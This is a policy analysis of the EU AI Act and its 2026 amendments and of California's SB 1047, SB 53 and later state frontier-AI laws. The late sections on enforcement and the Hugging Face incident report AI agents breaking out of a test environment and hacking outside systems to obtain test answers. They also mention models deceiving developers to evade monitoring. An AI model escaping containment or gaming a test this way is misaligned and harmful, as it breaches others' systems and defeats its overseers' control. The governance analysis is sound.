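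Two peaks are too few to tell with confidence whether public concern about AI is cyclical or on a rising trend. Both fit the record so far, and they differ mainly in what should happen once coverage of the autumn's warnings fades. If concern is on a rising trend, the next low in YouGov's extinction question should be well above the 36 per cent of late 2024. If concern falls back to about that level, autumn 2026 will look more like another brief rise, and people now preparing to enter the field will probably do much of their work after it has passed.

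## The EU AI Act: what could be changed, and when

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, from April 2021 to August 2024, and amended it in July 2026. People who took an interest late therefore had several chances to change it, but the later chances mostly suited people who had narrow requests or already had contacts in government.

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected European Parliament then amend the proposal. Once each has settled its position, negotiators from both meet the Commission in private to agree on a single text, and both bodies vote on the result. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the Council's compromises.

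### Early drafts and early campaigners

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. A few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, would be illegal. High-risk uses, such as screening job applications or assessing borrowers, would require risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems would face few duties or none. This structure remained through every later stage, so anyone who wanted a different kind of law, such as a licence for AI developers, needed to persuade the Commission before April 2021.

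Digital rights groups had started in time. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, launched a campaign against biometric mass surveillance in 2020. In January 2021 about sixty organisations asked the Commission to ban some uses of AI outright. The Commission's proposal restricted live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. That November more than a hundred organisations, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, published a joint list of demands for the Council and Parliament.

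The final Act contains versions of several of the groups' demands. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. People can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Europe's data protection authorities also wanted stricter rules, so the groups cannot take all the credit. The groups also had setbacks late in the process, when governments secured exceptions for the police and a complete exemption for national security.

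The proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. It regulated systems according to their intended use, so it had no obvious place for a model without a specific one. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, raised the problem in its 2021 response to the Commission's consultation. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency, drafted the first text on the subject. The draft largely excused developers of general-purpose systems. A company that turned such a system into a tool for screening job applicants, for example, would bear the legal duties.

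France held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022 and reversed this near exemption. Under its draft, the developer of a general-purpose system that others might use for high-risk purposes would itself have to meet many of the high-risk requirements. The Council made this change in about six months, before most voters had heard of large language models. At that stage, a few well-informed people could have had a large influence on the Act.

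OpenAI began lobbying on the AI Act at least five months before it released ChatGPT. Documents that *Time* magazine obtained and published in June 2023 show that the company met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a white paper that September. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. It also objected to an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. Parliament later dropped that idea, though the documents cannot show that OpenAI changed anyone's mind. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes.

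The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after that release. It kept the principle of the French draft but left the Commission to decide, within eighteen months of the Act's entry into force, how the requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. A newcomer could no longer change the Council's text, but this question, the most important one about these systems, was still undecided.

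### What ChatGPT changed

Parliament was still working on its position. Its members had proposed more than 3,000 amendments by the summer of 2022, and two members, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoş Tudorache of Romania, were leading the work on a compromise. ChatGPT made general-purpose AI central to that work.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It added duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of their training data, and register their models in an EU database. If a model generated text or images, its developer would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train it. These duties would apply whether or not anyone used the model for a high-risk purpose.

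This vote came only six and a half months after ChatGPT's release, but some groups managed to contribute. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, published a brief in which more than fifty experts and organisations, including people who had studied these systems for years, urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. Sam Altman said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and withdrew the remark within days.

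In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT was a focusing event that arrived when the other streams were nearly ready. The EU had a bill under negotiation, politicians responsible for finishing it, and a year of drafts that had defined general-purpose AI and shown who objected to regulating it. This early work by a few people in Brussels made it much easier for other advocates to join late, because they only had to persuade Parliament to extend an existing bill. In Washington, where Congress had no comparable bill before it, the same event led mostly to hearings.

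Companies still had far more access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry representatives attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12, and academics one. These figures measure only access, and events that autumn showed that one government's support could matter more than dozens of meetings.

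### The resistance of November 2023

Negotiations between Parliament and the Council began on the evening of Parliament's vote. The negotiators did not publish their drafts, so outsiders had to rely on leaks. By October they were moving towards a scheme with extra duties for the most powerful models. Then, at a meeting of officials on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models. About a week later they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first.

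France and Germany each had a young company that stood to gain. Three researchers had founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal. Its advisers and early shareholders included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the EU should regulate products built on models, not the models themselves. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, also wanted rules for uses rather than for the technology. In early November his company had announced a funding round of about $500 million at an event that Germany's economy minister attended.

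Both governments had reasons of their own, since they wanted European competitors to the American laboratories. We therefore cannot tell how much the companies' lobbying added. But Mistral was seven months old when France took a position close to the company's. Its adviser had spent three years in the government it needed to persuade. The hypothetical foundation from earlier sections, which needs 32 months to become effective, would still have been recruiting at that age.

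Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a final session over three days. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

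The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities that create systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate models trained with less compute on other grounds, such as their number of users. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral's first model had 7 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training compute in FLOP is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so Mistral would have had to train it on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more text than any developer was using. The compromise therefore kept binding rules but, for the time being, placed the heaviest ones on a few American companies.

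The resistance narrowed Parliament's proposal but did not defeat it. The three governments did not get a purely voluntary system, though codes of practice became a recognised way to comply with the binding rules. France kept expressing doubts until February 2024, when all member states approved the deal. Parliament passed the Act in March by 523 votes to 46. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

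### What was left to decide after adoption

The Act defines systemic risk in general terms and requires developers to assess it, but does not specify which risks to look for or what a good assessment involves. The Commission left these matters to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations signed up to take part, including many with no role in the original negotiations. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the working group chairs.

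The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Digital rights groups had wanted large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the drafters moved it to a set of risks for developers to consider. People worried about catastrophic risk thus won an important requirement after the Act had passed, though many of them had joined the debate later than the rights groups.

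The companies could also influence the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that leading developers had workshops with the drafters and other participants did not. Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

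The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

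A group that missed the chance to influence the Act and the code could therefore still help write standards for general-purpose models from the beginning. The work suits people with technical knowledge and a budget for years of committee meetings, which gives companies an advantage. The missed deadlines also show how slowly this route can produce anything a regulator can use.

The Commission can itself change some parts of the Act, including the compute threshold, through delegated acts. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the power to change the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also revoke the power at any time or veto a particular change within three months, a period they can extend by another three. Anyone who wants a different threshold therefore has to persuade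 the Commission and avoid an objection from Parliament or a sufficient majority of governments.

The Act's review dates provide more openings to change it, though a review does not oblige anyone to legislate. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must also report on parts of the Act, including how well supervision works, by August 2028, and on the Act as a whole by August 2029.

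If the 32-month foundation had started when the Commission published its proposal, it would have become effective in late December 2023, about two weeks after the political agreement. If it had started when ChatGPT was released, it would have become effective three weeks too late for the code of practice. Either way, it would have been effective before the EU reopened the Act in November 2025.

### How the Digital Omnibus reopened the Act

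Pressure to reopen the Act came mainly from business. In July 2025 the leaders of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of it for two years. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause. But the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill that would delay the high-risk rules and simplify others, as part of a wider plan to loosen EU digital law (Euronews, 2025).

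The Commission at first wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to when standards were ready. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, a transition period would have begun once the standards were available, and the rules would have applied to uses such as credit scoring by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for. But they chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so the rules cannot start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

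| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
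| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators failed to agree in late April, which Mondaq attributes to a dispute over products that already have their own safety laws. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported a deal by 8 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would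 have started. The process took just over eight months, about a fifth as long as the original Act took.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, describes an amendment that was presented at short notice and contested for a long time. The amendment moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the EU's separate law on machine safety. The Commission must write equivalent requirements there by August 2028, so the rules that will replace the AI Act's requirements for manufacturers do not exist yet. As Kingdon's account of interest groups suggests, an industry with a narrow request could obtain this change near the end of the process.

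Supporters of stricter rules also used the reopening. The Commission's proposal contained no new bans, but around the turn of the year, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and the outrage gave politicians a reason to add one. By early March 2026, according to member states' comments to the Council of the EU (2026), Slovenia was backing Spain's efforts to prohibit such content, though it warned against duplicating existing law. The ban covers systems intended to make these images and systems whose developers lack adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. It became law about seven months after the scandal, a short time made possible because politicians could attach it to an existing bill.

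Parliament and the Council also kept some duties that the Commission had wanted to remove. A company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, though with less information. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Developers with systems already on sale got four months to start marking AI-generated content, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

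The deadline strengthened these lawmakers' position. If they had refused to agree, the full high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August 2026 whether or not anyone was ready, so governments that badly wanted a delay had a reason to accept a new ban in return. Advocates of more regulation are better placed in a negotiation like this than in one where failure leaves no rule at all.

### Enforcement in late 2026

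The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place and expanded the role of the Commission's AI Office, which already had sole authority to enforce them. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The amending regulation allows it to inspect the premises of companies under this wider supervision and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to make them cooperate. The regulation also calls for adequate staff and money, but "without prejudice" to the EU's budget process, so the office still depends on that process to get them.

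That wording matters because the office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people just before the main powers took effect on 2 August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the gap is wide enough that increasing staff is a plausible goal for people who turn to AI governance late.

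The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers. Its stronger powers let it demand access to a model, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the new powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and by 1 September Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) had reported that dozens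 of companies received requests.

A series of incidents had made these questions urgent. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. On 11 September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause the year before, told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also mentioned recalling models, the Act's most severe remedy.

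It is less clear whether the Act covers such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Act's main duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, but a model can do damage during internal tests, before anyone decides to sell it. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the incidents as the first real test of whether the EU can enforce its rules. If the Commission decides that its powers do not cover internal tests, closing the gap will probably require another amendment. The gap also supports Ball's warning about laws that apply only at release. Lawmakers wrote these rules in 2023, when release seemed the obvious point to regulate a model.

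### Entrenched, or open to those who want less?

Despite the delays, the Act still sorts uses by risk and keeps its bans and its rules for general-purpose models. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says Brussels only bought more time. His disappointment suggests that critics were not able to rewrite the law freely. Companies and officials had also already invested in the existing system, and Pierson thought that set-up costs of this kind make rules last.

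A delay can have permanent effects. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect must meet them only if their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the rules. The Omnibus gave companies sixteen more months to put such systems on the market. Systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

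Those who wanted less regulation also chose the timing and subject of the reopening. Supporters of stricter rules added a ban on an especially unpopular use of AI, but nobody persuaded the Commission to propose tougher duties for the most powerful models. Lobbying budgets may explain part of this. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. These totals cover all digital policy, and the missing standards would have made some delay attractive even without lobbying.

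The EU postponed the rules that early campaigners had worked hardest for. The required assessments of effects on fundamental rights are part of the high-risk rules, which were delayed to December 2027. The duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late and in a hurry, took effect on schedule. High-risk rules need dozens of standards and 27 sets of national authorities, whereas a single office in Brussels can enforce the duties on model developers with the help of a code of practice. Whether a rule took effect on time seems to have depended more on how many standards and authorities it needed than on how early someone proposed it.

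This record partly supports both sides of the argument about late arrival. Early campaigners helped shape the Act's bans, and nobody who came later changed its basic design. But the rules most relevant to advanced AI date mostly from 2023 and 2025. The latecomers who influenced them had an ally in government, technical knowledge that the drafters needed, or a narrow request that fitted a bill already under negotiation.

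Another reopening is under way through negotiations on a separate omnibus on data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that member states agreed in October to support freer use of personal data for training AI. The high-risk rules may also return to the agenda. Only one of the required standards had been published by October 2026, so companies could have the same grounds for another delay as December 2027 approaches. Groups that want the rules to start on time have about a year to get the standards finished and the national authorities staffed.

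## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed its veto

California has tried twice to regulate the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both, so comparing them is a fairly direct way to see what was lost when the first bill failed. New York and Illinois passed their own laws soon afterwards, which complicates the comparison.

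### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computing. Probably no model on sale in 2024 was that large. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

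Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol, precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

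The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

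Companies objected most to the bill's liability provisions. It required developers to take reasonable care, the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. A court would have considered how good a company's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether the company had followed it. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation at any time, but the largest fines would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations.

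### Concessions on the way to the governor

Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that the first version let a developer make a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one. Later versions dropped this provision. The first version also covered cheaper models that performed as well as those above the compute threshold, so it would have reached more companies as training methods improved. Legislators removed that coverage when they added the $100 million minimum, which reassured start-ups and universities.

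Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, feared having to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The sponsors therefore limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. This was a large concession, because a dangerous model is hardest to stop once other people have copies of it.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The August amendments, which went furthest, removed criminal penalties for lying to the state and replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care. The attorney general lost the power to seek large fines before any harm or imminent danger. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that, shortly before a committee vote, legislators also replaced a planned new regulator with a nine-member Board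 of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Senate opposition rose from one vote to nine in three months, while amendments weakened the bill. Opponents seem to have organised as the bill came closer to passing, regardless of its content, though it might have lost more votes without the amendments.

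### Supporters, opponents and two kinds of poll

The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company would have had to comply, also supported it.

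OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would hurt academic and open-source research. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Newsom therefore faced a split among AI researchers and within his own party.

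A poll commissioned by the bill's supporters found that 77 per cent of Californians backed requiring companies to test AI models for safety. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill as requiring safety tests and making companies liable for catastrophes they had not taken proper precautions against. It found 59 per cent support in July and 70 per cent in late August. But an August poll by the Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against.

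The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out bureaucrats' orders, and that companies might leave California. By then, however, the bill's $100 million minimum exempted almost every start-up. The supporters' questions also favoured their own side, since few people object to safety tests when nobody mentions a drawback. The 49-point gap between two polls on roughly the same subject suggests that most people had no fixed opinion of the bill, and it meant Newsom could have cited a poll whether he signed or vetoed it.

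### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

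Responding to the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out that the veto message criticised the bill for doing both too little and too much. The objections do support different changes, since concern about small models is a reason to cover more of them, but the objection about basic functions favours requiring less of large models.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is better evidence of what he objected to in SB 1047. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold, though it reserves most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 1047, it applies whether or not anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. It drops the audits, the shutdown duty, the liability and the board, all of which the industry had fought. This fits the view that pressure from companies and national Democrats influenced the veto more than the threshold did. Twelve days before the veto,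 Newsom told a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect on AI development, particularly on open-source work. Some commentators also suspected that he was thinking of a presidential campaign. But he may have come to accept the threshold in the year after the veto, once experts he had chosen had studied the question.

Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each house. The bill had that in the Senate, where 27 of the 40 votes are enough, but it was six votes short in the Assembly. In any case, California's legislature had not overridden a governor since about 1980. In August 2024 Wiener had a finished text, a majority in both houses and considerable public attention, but he did not have the governor's support.

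### How the bill came back

On the day of the veto, Economic Security California Action said that Newsom had given up "our country's most promising opportunity" for AI guardrails. In their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, still promised to keep working on legislation. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto but also expected more work on AI standards the following year (CalChamber (2024)). Newsom had also promised to work with the legislature on a new approach, and campaigners could hold him to that.

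Newsom asked a group of experts to help him find that approach, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported the same day. Its leaders were Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June. The report's central idea was "trust but verify": companies know most about their own models, so they should design their own safety practices, but also disclose evidence that outsiders can check.

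*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve co-authors including Cuéllar, presents this as a way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's, because a law that mainly produces evidence should make the next law better. Ball, who was one of the study's advisers before he joined OpenAI, holds a similar position.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it in May. On 9 July, three weeks after the experts' final report, he added transparency duties for the largest companies. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the governor's working group. That made the bill harder for Newsom to reject. Anthropic endorsed it in September. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records 59 Assembly votes in favour, eleven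 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8.

Newcomers had two chances to influence the result, first when the draft report was open to public comment and then during two months of amendments. The hypothetical foundation that started work when ChatGPT came out would have been ready at the end of July 2025, too late for the report but about six weeks before the final votes. But those weeks mostly went well for companies. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also found that late amendments had reduced the number of employees the bill protected.

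### What survived and what was lost

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training; most duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million |
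| Safety plan | Publish and follow a plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan of the company's own design |
| Release | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal once the company publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
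| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No requirement |
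| Changes to the threshold | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
| Use inside the company | No regular report on this alone | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |

SB 53 kept the published plans, incident reports, some whistleblower protections and the planning for CalCompute. It dropped the rules that would have let a court or an auditor decide whether a company had been careful enough. A company still breaks the law if it ignores its own plan, but it can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be required to publish a plan.

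Whistleblower protections also became narrower. SB 53's special protections probably don't cover an engineer who trains models but isn't responsible for managing their risks, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. The final version has a state department recommend changes instead, so only another bill can change the threshold.

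Some of SB 53's additions are useful. Every three months or so, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which matters if AI will do much of its most important work before release. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a wider rule than SB 1047's ban on false statements about a safety protocol. It lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which would make a later move to federal law easier.

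### New York followed California, and Illinois went further

State bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's legislature was an exception at first. In June 2025, nine months after Newsom's veto, it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act would have adopted SB 1047's central rule, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have given developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

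Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York governors can negotiate such changes before signing. The amended version dropped the ban on risky releases and borrowed much of SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. It lowered the fines to $1 million, and to $3 million for repeat violations. It kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

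SB 53 was already law when Hochul negotiated New York's bill, so companies could argue that a second state should match it. Pierson described this coordination effect. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, companies would have had to make the same argument for a much stricter text. The veto may therefore have deprived New York of a stronger law too, though Hochul might have weakened the bill anyway.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, except that Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire independent auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers take effect in January 2027, but large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits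 begin only in January 2028. SB 1047's audits would have started in January 2026, so the country will get compulsory audits two years later than it might have. They will mostly cover the same companies that SB 1047 would have, because the leading developers sell their models everywhere.

California has since returned to auditing as well. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a state-recognised system of AI auditors and independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Recognising auditors doesn't by itself require developers to hire them, but it should ease the shortage of qualified people that Brundage complained about.

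### The Hugging Face hack

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit describes about 700 AI agents attacking for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Pho reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

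The definitions explain why. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model, tampering with it or a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets, and nobody has reported any injuries.

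SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI's lawyers might have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the bar for reporting would have been much lower. Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. A prompt report would not have prevented the hack, but SB 1047 would also have required developers to take precautions before training started.

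On 21 August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had once opposed the law. OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face hack but might miss other kinds of incident. The legislature's session ended ten days after the request, which left little time to amend the law. In November, Ziosi et al. still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed.

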